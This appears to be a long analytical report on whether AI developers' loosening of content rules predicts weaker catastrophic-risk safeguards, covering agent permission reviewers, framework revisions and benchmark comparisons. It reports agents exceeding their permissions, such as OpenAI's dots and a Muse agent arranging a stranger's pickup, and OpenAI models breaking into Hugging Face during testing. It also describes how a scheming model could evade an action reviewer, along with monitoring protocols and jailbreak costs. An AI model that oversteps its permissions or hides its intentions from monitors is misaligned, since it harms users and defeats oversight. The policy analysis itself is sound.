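In April 2026 OpenAI added a feature called Auto-review to Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the computer and the internet, and must ask the user before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review, a second AI model decides instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, and that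 the reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review. The reviewer rejected 7 of them. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases, and the other 3 reached the user.

OpenAI's reasons were partly about productivity and partly about safety. The prompts frustrated users and often made long unattended sessions impossible. Frustrated users switched to a mode with no restrictions, allowed whole classes of commands in advance, or approved commands they did not understand. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, users must still make some decisions themselves, such as approving which apps Codex may operate on their computer.

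Anthropic gave similar reasons in August, when it made its equivalent, auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps.

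Most commands are harmless, so users could have approved 97 percent of them without being careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Combining the testers' review with auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

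By these figures, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than the testers allowed. Agents work longer in this mode, but Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete only about 25 percent more code changes. If dangerous attempts increase by a similar proportion, the typical user is safer than before.

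Auto mode may not make a careful user safer. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer in charge of a live database would probably read the prompts more closely. When auto mode was still optional, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and the classifier missed 17 percent. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company called the feature "arguably a regression" for someone who manually checks every action. The August change therefore weakened the default for careful users, who can still switch auto mode off, and probably strengthened it for everyone else.

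Neither company's reviewer does much about scheming, the most serious autonomy risk, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against it. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. But users who approved nearly every prompt were unlikely to catch a scheming model either, so replacing them lost little protection against scheming.

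### Always-on assistants and the pressure of convenience

Companies now sell agents that keep working between conversations and can send email, browse and shop. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025), OpenAI promised that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer. Users define what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

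OpenAI's tests suggest that these agents exceed their permissions more often as they do more tasks. The company gave dots a first task, five or ten related ones, and then a final task, often changing what the dots had permission to do without saying so. Dots exceeded their permissions in 8.6 percent of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7 percent with ten. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, but no severe ones. After testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, the company tightened its rules on when dots must ask for confirmation.

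OpenAI planned to make dots available to eligible large organisations on 18 November unless their administrators opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. This changes who has access to the agent, but each user still sets its permissions.

Meta, by contrast, kept a firm rule on spending. Its agent, Muse, needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already saved a payment method (GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026)). But an agent can still cause many problems that a purchase rule doesn't cover. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. Meta began investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its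 permissions.

Convenience seems to affect these limits much as it affects content rules. The clearest case is internet access for the cloud version of Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company launched the agent without internet access, partly to prevent prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file hijack an agent. After users told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves, it let them choose which sites the agent could reach, but left access off by default.

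Altman's defence of erotica also rested on adults' right to accept risks for themselves. Anthropic eased its ban on political content because users said it blocked legitimate work, and OpenAI made a similar case for Auto-review. Of the three catastrophic-risk domains, autonomy therefore best supports the common-cause hypothesis, at least for limits that customers deal with directly. Someone who saw the content rules loosen in 2025 could reasonably have predicted that agents would soon ask permission less often.

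The prediction is less useful for safeguards against mass harm. A user who lets an agent onto the internet mostly risks her own files and accounts, though a hijacked agent could also leak her customers' data or attack someone else's computer. Altman's distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others is therefore harder to apply to agents than to erotica. Developers can also give agents broad permissions while holding back a more capable model. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its dots agents less than a day after it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

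### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also loosen a safeguard by reading its own rules narrowly. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model has high cyber capability, meant to stop the AI itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The allegation could matter legally because SB 53, a California law in force since January, requires major developers to follow their published frameworks and not mislead people about compliance. Violations can cost millions of dollars.

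OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

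Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

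OpenAI's position is defensible if its framework was really ambiguous, because a company has to settle on some reading and it published the one it chose. Its handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on indirect tests to justify leaving out the extra safeguards. Yet in the same system card it promoted the model's ability to "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Long-running coding tasks may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but if OpenAI had applied the same caution to both questions, it would probably have added the safeguards.

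The case belongs on a list of possible loosenings, marked as disputed. It also gives the common-cause hypothesis some support, because competition is a plausible motive. Nolan describes the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. But no one has produced evidence that competition influenced how OpenAI read its framework, and the company could have avoided the dispute by rating the model below High in cybersecurity.

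### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face break-in

Five months later, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so the danger of AI acting without authorisation was no longer hypothetical. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. The two-week pause in training and the hold on its largest planned run were part of the same response.

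OpenAI then tightened three main safeguards on its internal work. It required stronger isolation for untrusted code, so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet or other internal networks. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who must pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

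These measures are burdensome and customers had not asked for any of them, so they are evidence against the idea that OpenAI loosens whatever slows it down. However, the company adopted them after an accident, when the reputational and legal risks of doing nothing had risen sharply. They are therefore weaker evidence of its willingness to adopt such measures than they would have been a month earlier.

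OpenAI and Anthropic both kept developing frontier models, and Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI left the text of its Preparedness Framework unchanged at first, but said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing one and promised a revision.

Critics wanted OpenAI to apply its existing framework. In late July Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models involved in the break-in appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. The head of the Midas Project agreed. In August OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. If the critics were right about the earlier models, OpenAI's own rules required it to pause sooner and more fully than it did.

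The break-in changed how much disruption OpenAI was willing to impose on customers. In February it had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need extra safeguards against misalignment, but in September it released the far more capable Astra with a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all use involving tools. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Five months earlier, it had introduced Auto-review to remove the same kind of interruptions.

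## Reading the revisions of written safety commitments

When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework in February 2026, the two sides disagreed about what the existing text meant. Developers can also change the text. These revisions are more direct evidence about catastrophic-risk safeguards than a chatbot's behaviour is, because they change the rules for those risks, so readers don't have to infer a company's attitude to virology from its attitude to erotica. Anyone can also compare two versions of a framework, which outsiders cannot do with a classifier or an internal monitor.

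The drawback is that a framework contains promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

### Zhu's count of weakened commitments

*Silent Revision*, published in September 2026 by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, is the most thorough comparison of versions. It covers the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Only seven had revised theirs by July 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu traced 710 instances of a commitment across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

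Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company takes on a practice, with wording from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment from the earlier version in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses or what has to happen as a result. Rewording with the same force did not count. If a company made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu recorded a weakening.

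The companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these, or 75 percent, they weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share is 70 percent without the mixed cases. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, so the companies weakened, removed or relocated about 43 percent of them, strengthened 14 percent and left the rest materially unchanged.

The 75 percent excludes 173 commitments that were new in the later versions. These matter because a company that drops an old promise may write a better one elsewhere. In the last column below, every addition counts as a strengthening, which is the most generous assumption. "Weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

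| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Share weakened, without additions | Share weakened, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 50% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 22% |
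| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 55% |
| All twelve pairs | 230 | 76 | 173 | 75% | 48% |

On the generous assumption, weakenings fall to just under half of all changes. But Meta alone made a third of the additions, and weakenings are still the majority at OpenAI and Anthropic. In its 2026 revision, Google DeepMind tightened more than it loosened.

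None of these figures accounts for how important each change is. Microsoft now reviews its framework every twelve months instead of every six, and that counts as one weakening. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold and now promises to release one only with sufficient mitigations, which also counts as one weakening. The fifty-seven additions might or might not make up for Meta's change.

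Zhu also checked how clearly the companies described their changes. The check covered 392 material changes, including additions, and left out xAI, which published no account of any revision. For 118 changes, the company did not identify the change even in general terms. For another 134, it named the type of commitment but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction. Together these make up 64 percent of the changes. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September 2025 it removed the number and dates and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

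By this measure the companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Their accounts left out the two kinds of change entirely at similar rates, 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Most of the gap arose because, when companies weakened a commitment, they more often mentioned the subject without saying that the rule had become weaker. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The companies may have been concealing weakenings, or the people who write these accounts may simply be keener to describe what is new.

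No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model assisted with the first pass and two others checked a sample of fifty changes, so Anthropic's AI helped to judge Anthropic's policy as well as its rivals'. The two checking models agreed closely with Zhu about the direction of change, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, so the 75 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

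Zhu had no comparison group either. Banks or airlines may also weaken their voluntary safety policies more often than they strengthen them. If so, the finding that three in every four changes were weakenings would reflect how companies behave in general rather than unusual pressure on AI developers.

### What xAI took out of its framework

An earlier study examined some of the same revisions by a different method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), first posted in December, scored all twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and xAI's was 16 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so developers could improve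 a great deal by adopting promises that competitors have already made.

Like Zhu, Stelling and colleagues assessed documents and took them at face value, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. Their scores also depend on judgement, although they published their reasoning for each one.

Their comparison of xAI's February 2025 draft with the August 2025 version is more useful here than the score. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In August it wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but changed this to "may notify" in August. It removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, too. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

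The thresholds came from a draft, so xAI may never have considered itself bound by them. The August version also improved on the draft in places, and Stelling and colleagues rated xAI's published account of how someone might build a biological or chemical weapon among the most detailed of any developer's. Still, removing a limit after a model has passed it is what a sceptic would expect from a company unwilling to be constrained, and xAI gave no explanation that might suggest otherwise.

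xAI revised the framework twice more. The December 2025 changes were small and mostly tightened it. Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty, which required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI replaced it with general language about acceptable risk. The old limit was lenient, but outsiders could check whether xAI had met it.

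### Persuasion and rivals in OpenAI's revision

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it explained that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content.

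The decision left persuasion to OpenAI's Model Spec, usage rules and misuse investigations, which turned a catastrophic-risk safeguard into something close to a content rule. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made it voluntary for OpenAI to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. In this one area, relaxing the content rules later would weaken the safeguard, because those rules are now a large part of it.

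That protection may never have been against catastrophe. A chatbot that shifts opinions before an election could do serious damage without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the damage would be hard to measure. Fortune also noted that persuasiveness is not dangerous in itself. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI took up the subject again in May 2026, when it listed harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document written to meet new legal requirements.

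In the same revision, OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked capabilities to a list of research topics, and gave less priority to safety drills. It had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but a new clause leaves such testing to the company's discretion. According to Zhu, none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions the change to outside testing.

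OpenAI's description of the revision as a sharper focus fits what it did in biology, where it added the two monitors for ChatGPT agent three months later. The new framework also introduced Safeguards Reports, in which staff must list the ways a severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard and give evidence that the safeguard works. OpenAI had previously judged safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called "flawed".

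The clause about competitors is harder to describe as sharper focus. It lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall danger does not meaningfully rise. OpenAI also promises to stay "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information supporting this claim.

The clause is based on the idea that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but a safeguard can still stop attackers whom a rival's model has turned away. Suppose 100 attackers first try a rival's model, which stops 40 of them, and those 40 then turn to OpenAI. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent, 2 more attackers succeed, making 62 in all. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop 60 percent, 16 more succeed, making 76. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but 14 more attacks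 would succeed. The condition about overall danger should therefore prevent a relaxation of this size, although OpenAI itself decides whether an increase is meaningful.

The clause is good evidence for the version of the common-cause hypothesis in which competition is the cause, because OpenAI wrote that a rival's behaviour could lead it to lower its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI will lower them, because the company also promised to announce any adjustment, and a company planning to lower its safeguards secretly would have little reason to promise that.

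### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Anthropic made a bigger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind. The company had described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. If its models became too dangerous for the protections it had, Anthropic would pause. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, also included a promise to delete a model's files in some circumstances if the company could not secure them.

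Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without these promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

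Anthropic's main reason for giving up the commitment is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a conflict it expected, before any rival had forced it to choose.

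Another reason concerns incentives. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a model had crossed a threshold would have obliged Anthropic to adopt very demanding protections or pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any rule that a company enforces on itself has this flaw, but it is not always decisive. OpenAI kept its rule about halting development at the Critical threshold and still declared that Astra had reached it, although it interpreted "halt" loosely.

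Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, including the biology classifiers, regardless of what others do. It also promised to try to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost. A narrower form of the pause commitment remains. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads its competitors, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. The promise therefore applies when it is easiest to keep, because a developer with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind. It does not apply when no developer has a significant lead, which is when the danger of a race is greatest.

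In exchange, Anthropic introduced a public list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports have already proved useful, since Anthropic used the August 2026 report to disclose the lapse in its biology classifiers for contractors. It might have disclosed the lapse under the old policy too, but the new reports gave it a regular occasion to look for such failures and describe them.

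Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, similarly acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

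The widespread impression that Anthropic would pause was useful, however, because it meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation. An actual pause would also have shown governments that the danger was serious. If the company instead admits in a report that the risk is too high but continues anyway, that is unlikely to have the same effect.

The revision did not change how strict Anthropic's safeguards were in absolute terms, but it weakened the guarantee that they would be strong enough for its models' capabilities. The pause was the mechanism that would have prevented those capabilities from outpacing the safeguards.

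### Whether weakening a commitment can be learning

Developers wrote the first frameworks before anyone had used one, and some of the early rules were poor. Anthropic referred to a stricter level called ASL-4 but never clearly defined it. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels because they played no part in its decisions. A count like Zhu's may record such a repair as a weakening if it replaces a precise but useless rule with a flexible one. Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the changes they criticised may reflect learning, and their main complaint is that companies did not explain the changes.

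Learning alone does not explain why the changes run so heavily in one direction. If the early rules had been wrong at random, some would have been too strict and others too lax, and the corrections would roughly balance. A better version of the objection is that companies promised too much when keeping the promises took little effort, then found them burdensome. This probably explains a good deal of the pattern. But a company that drops a commitment because it has become burdensome is doing what critics fear, even if it has also learned something.

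A revision looks more like learning if it comes well before the rule would bind and if something else then guards against the same danger. OpenAI's new method for judging biological safeguards meets both conditions, since it replaced a bad test with a better one and the company had to use it within months, while xAI's deletion of its thresholds met neither condition.

In another troubling case, from May 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic had weakened the part of its ASL-3 security standard that deals with insiders one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. They found no justification for the change. Anthropic's protection still became stricter overall that month because it added new classifiers and security controls. Zhu's 75 percent does not include this change because Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the revision, and Zhu did not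 trace most revisions of that kind.

The withdrawal of the pause falls in between. Anthropic acted before the commitment bound it and explained itself at length, which counts in its favour. But it did not replace the pause with anything that would stop a dangerous release, and its explanation was incomplete. Anthropic's policy page offers marked-up copies of several smaller revisions but none for version 3.0, and Zhu judged that the company's account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

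### Dates and reasons beside those of the content rules

If the same pressure loosens both kinds of rule, the changes should come close together and developers might give similar reasons for them.

| Framework revision | Developer's main reason | Same developer's nearby content-rule change | Reason for that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Focus on the most severe risks | Sensitive topics opened, February 2025 | Intellectual freedom |
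| xAI, August 2025 | None published | Sexualised features, July and August 2025 | Launched as product features |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Competitors may not match a pause | Political ban eased, August 2025 | Users said it blocked legitimate work |
| xAI, June 2026 | None published | Image editing restricted, January 2026 | Followed public and regulatory objections |

xAI's changes in the summer of 2025 fit the common-cause hypothesis best. It added sexualised features and weakened its draft framework within about two months. But it also weakened the framework in June 2026, five months after tightening its rules on images, so the two did not keep moving together. OpenAI's revisions were two months apart and both loosened rules. That is weak evidence, because the company changes its policies so often.

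The companies' stated reasons favour treating content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards separately. OpenAI and Anthropic cited users' freedom and legitimate work for their content changes, and measurement, severity and competitors for their framework changes. Companies choose the reasons they publish, so competition may well have influenced the content rules too. But Anthropic openly cited competition when it gave up a far more important commitment, so it is less likely to have been hiding that motive when it said it eased the political ban because of complaints.

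These revisions are the strongest evidence so far that developers will loosen catastrophic-risk rules, and they support Adler's general worry about competition better than ChatGPT's content rules do. But they are poor evidence that content rules give advance warning. The texts became weaker while the biology safeguards in use became stricter, so even the frameworks did not predict what the companies would do over the following months. The companies mostly gave up promises about more dangerous future models.

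Anthropic and OpenAI also loosened their content rules too late for this to serve as an early warning. Anthropic revised its framework in October 2024, four months before OpenAI opened up sensitive topics and ten months before Anthropic eased its own political rules. Of the revision's 57 changes to existing commitments, 47 weakened them. Anthropic had originally promised to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind, but in the revision it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account, so a reader would have had to compare the two versions to notice it.

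## Comparing developers with one another

Comparing developers at about the same time can also test the common-cause hypothesis, at least the version in which the cause is a developer's careless disposition. If that version is right, the developers that refuse the fewest content requests should also have the weakest safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Nine developers on content, cyber and virology

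The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects test results for most of the leading developers, including results from two tests that are useful here. Stanford University runs AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse under company policies or emerging regulations. One group of requests concerns harmful content, and another concerns cybersecurity and operational misuse. The Center for AI Safety's test uses expert-level virology questions that specialists have marked as too hazardous to answer. Lower scores are better on the virology test, so the score must be the share of questions that a model answers.

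| Developer | Model | Harmful content requests refused | Cyber and operational requests refused | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (China) | GLM 5.1 | 92% | 94% | 98.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 87% | 89% | 84.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 75% | 42.3% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 81% | 99.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 82% | 78% | 99.5% |
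| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 55% | Not tested |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 70% | 78% | 43.9% |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 2512 | 42% | 21% | 100% |

The results date from May 2026, except for Meta's. The index has no scores for Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, so Meta's row uses an older model's results from *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

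The content column is an imperfect measure of permissiveness because it covers material such as child sexual abuse imagery. A company could refuse every request in the test and still allow erotica, insults and political opinions. The column does put xAI near the bottom, which agrees with Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a January review that called Grok's content moderation "failing".

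The virology column is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card shows that the company treats even its everyday chat model as High in biology and applies the matching safeguards, yet GPT-5.5 answered 84 percent of the questions. OpenAI may consider many of them acceptable to answer, since its High threshold concerns help for novices and these are questions an expert would ask.

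A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, -1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Calculating it for content and virology means leaving out Meta and ranking the other eight developers from strictest to most permissive on each test. On content, the order follows the table, from Z.ai at 1 to Mistral at 8. On virology, Anthropic is 1, xAI 2, OpenAI 3 and Z.ai 4. Google DeepMind and Alibaba tie at 5.5, and DeepSeek and Mistral tie at 7.5.

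The next step is to subtract one rank from the other for each developer and square the difference. This gives 9 for Z.ai, 1 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic, 2.25 for Google DeepMind, 0.25 for Alibaba, 2.25 for DeepSeek, 25 for xAI and 0.25 for Mistral. The total is 44. With eight developers, the correlation is 1 - (6 × 44) / (8 × 63), or 0.48.

Developers with stricter content rules therefore tend to have stricter virology safeguards, but the correlation is only moderate. If the eight developers were ordered at random, the two rankings would agree at least this well about one time in eight. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI alone, the correlation is exactly zero.

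xAI accounts for more than half of the total disagreement, and without it the correlation would be 0.84. There is no good reason to leave it out, though. Among the large American developers, xAI has the most permissive chatbot, so it is the company for which the common-cause hypothesis makes its clearest prediction.

Replacing virology with the cyber column raises the correlation for the eight developers to 0.79. Part of that correlation probably comes from using one benchmark for both measures, since a model trained to refuse anything that looks like a policy violation will score well on both. Individual scores can also be wrong. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.96 on a set of questions about discrimination, but the 2026 index lists its successor at 0.00, which looks more like a malfunction in the test than a real difference between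 the models.

### xAI's filter and how easily people get past it

xAI started late. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that its competitors usually publish, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. By November it had a filter for requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported testing it on a set of such requests. The company was therefore strengthening this safeguard in the same half-year in which it gave Grok sexualised features.

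According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026), the filter refused almost all direct requests of this kind. In the company's own tests of harmful chat requests in general, jailbreaks worked at most 2 percent of the time. Grok did much worse as an agent. It complied with 30 percent of the harmful tasks in one test, and planted instructions hijacked it in 33 percent of attempts in another.

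Outside testers found Grok's chat safeguards much weaker than xAI's figures suggest. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four developers' models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that Grok was the weaker of the two. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would likely cost more than $14,000. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that a model can pass the test and still be insecure, although any model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art protection.

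In FAR.AI's ordering of the four American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic tie for first, followed by Google DeepMind and then xAI. This is nearly the same as their order on content, and the correlation rises from zero to 0.95. Some of the models differ from those in the table, and with only four developers, Google DeepMind and xAI would land in the last two places in this order by chance one time in twelve. Still, resistance to jailbreaks is the more important measure for catastrophic misuse, because someone trying to build a weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal. xAI fits the common-cause hypothesis on this measure but not on direct requests.

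Grok improved again soon afterwards. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) presents results from LatchBio, an outside evaluator whose test hides hazards in realistic research tasks, such as in mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of these tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones. No other model exceeded 50 percent on both measures. LatchBio also reports that the version it tested did significantly better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, and that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning instead of a separate filter.

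The best model in the test still failed to refuse four in ten disguised hazards, and LatchBio did not repeat FAR.AI's attacks, so the weakness FAR.AI found may remain. But xAI's biological safeguards became stricter over the same year that it weakened its written framework. A prediction based on Grok's companions, or on the framework, would have gotten the direction of that change wrong.

### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Google DeepMind

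DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors. Yet the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models, found DeepSeek's safeguards weak, and V4 Pro answered every hazardous virology question in the May test. Chinese developers have to censor political speech, so DeepSeek's censorship is little evidence of its own attitude to risk. The contrast between its strictness about speech and its laxity about weapons is therefore weaker evidence about a general disposition than it would be if the company had chosen its speech rules freely.

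Z.ai shows a similar pattern even with politics set aside. GLM 5.1 refused more harmful content than any other model in the table, but answered 98.4 percent of the virology questions. Its refusals may simply be poorly targeted. It scored 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, while every other model listed in the index scored at least 0.75. The law may matter here too, since the Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety.

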